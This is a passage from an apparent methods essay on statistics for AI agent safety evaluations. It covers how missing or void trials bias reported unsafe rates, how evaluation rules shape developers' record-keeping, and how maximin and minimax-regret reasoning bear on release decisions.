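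A 5% ceiling on missing trials works well for large rates and badly for small ones. On one benchmark, the most effective group of attacks succeeded against an undefended Qwen model 88.5% of the time, and the defence reduced this to 0.42%. If 5% of the trials behind each rate were missing, the first rate would be between 84.1% and 89.1%, and the second between 0.4% and 5.4%. The undefended agent would look about as vulnerable as reported, but the defended agent's true rate could be 13 times the reported one.

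The 500-trial agent has a missing share of exactly 5%, so it would stay in the primary table with a reported unsafe rate of about 1%, although its worst-case bound is 6%. A more useful tolerance depends on the release limit L. The agent passes whatever happened in the missing trials if

m ≤ L × n − k

If 5 of 500 trials are known to be unsafe, the worst-case unsafe rate stays within a 2% limit with up to 5 missing outcomes, and within an 8% limit with up to 35. A 5% ceiling on missing outcomes allows 25, so it is too lax for the 2% limit and stricter than necessary for the 8% limit.

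An overall tolerance can also hide a problem with one system. In DEPUTYBENCH, Zhao and Lin paired requests the agent should refuse with similar ones it should carry out. They voided 174 (2.6%) of the 6,768 runs with legitimate requests because the agent asked the user to verify something and the test had no reply ready. GPT 6 Luna accounted for 67 of these, or 11.9% of its own runs.

When Zhao and Lin excluded the void runs, GPT 6 Luna handled both requests in a pair correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for Seed 2.1 Turbo. When they counted the void runs as failures, their rates were almost equal, at 56.9% and 56.0%.

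For a new study with 29 tasks, Zhao and Lin prepared replies to verification requests, which removed the cause of the void runs. Before seeing the results, they also committed to repeating the analysis with any void runs on legitimate requests counted as failures, and to reporting provider blocks, infrastructure errors and cut-off runs separately. None of the 2,784 runs were void or blocked, so these extra analyses matched the main one. The agents hit a cap on tool use in ten runs, and leaving those out did not change the conclusions.

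### What each rule rewards

The rule for missing outcomes also affects how carefully a developer keeps its records. Suppose 10 of 500 trials were unsafe, a rate of 2%, and the developer loses the logs of five of the unsafe trials. If evaluators drop the missing trials, the rate falls to 5/495, or 1.01%. If they count missing trials as unsafe, the rate stays at 2% and the developer gains nothing. Under that second rule, losing the log of a safe trial would raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points, which gives the developer a reason to protect every record.

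Dropping missing outcomes can unintentionally reward a system for failing. In one part of *DRAFT-Bench*, Claude Code ran out of time on 4 of 11 design briefs and passed the other 7. Its average score on those 7 was 1.000, compared with 0.946 for Codex, even though Codex completed and passed all 11. Pan and Wang warn that comparing only scored outputs can favour the system with more missing outcomes.

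Counting every missing trial as unsafe also penalises developers for faults they can't control. If a cloud outage stopped 25 of 500 trials, any agent would fail the 2% limit. The rule can even discourage safe behaviour. If evaluators count each takeover of the hospital robot as a collision, the hospital can improve the robot's score by telling attendants to step in less often.

Evaluators can reduce this unfairness by having someone other than the developer keep the logs and decide which failures were outages. That person should rely on facts that don't depend on the agent, such as the provider's record of when its service was down. Evaluators can then rerun every trial from the affected period, including those that finished, so that nobody can choose which trials to rerun based on their outcomes.

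### Acting on an interval

A company that waits after an inconclusive test has chosen to keep its current system. Manski describes a similar convention in medicine, where the usual recommendation is to keep the standard treatment if a trial doesn't find a statistically significant difference between it and a new one. Keeping the current system may be the right choice, but that depends on what the company stands to lose by keeping it or by replacing it.

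Suppose each unsafe event causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing the agent brings benefits of 2 units per 100 tasks. Release is then worthwhile if the unsafe rate is below 2%. At 1%, the company gains 1 unit per 100 tasks, and at 6% it loses 4. If it holds the agent back, it gains and loses nothing.

A company that wants to guard against the worst outcome can choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. It can instead choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option at the true rate would have yielded.

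| Decision | Result at 1% | Result at 6% | Worst result | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +1 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Release to a fifth of users | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Guarding against the worst outcome means holding the agent back. Minimising the maximum regret also favours holding back over a full release. But releasing the agent to a fifth of users has a lower maximum regret than either, because it limits both the harm if the rate is high and the lost benefit if it is low.

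The two approaches can also lead to different decisions about a full release. If the company finds from the logs that 18 of the 25 missing trials were safe, the interval narrows to between 1% and 2.4%. The worst result of a full release is then a loss of 0.4, so a company guarding against the worst outcome would still hold the agent back. The maximum regret is 0.4 for a full release and 1 for holding back, so a company minimising maximum regret would release the agent. This assumes that the 500 trials are representative. A company that wants to allow for sampling error can use confidence limits in place of the bounds.

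Guarding against the worst outcome gives no weight to the benefits of release, so a company may hold back a useful agent because of a few missing trials. Minimising regret includes those benefits, but the company must measure them in the same units as the harm, which is difficult if an unsafe event could kill someone. The case for a partial release also assumes that releasing the agent to a fifth of the users would cause a fifth of the harm. That is plausible for deleted files, but if the agent publishes a dangerous secret, the damage is the same however few people were using it.
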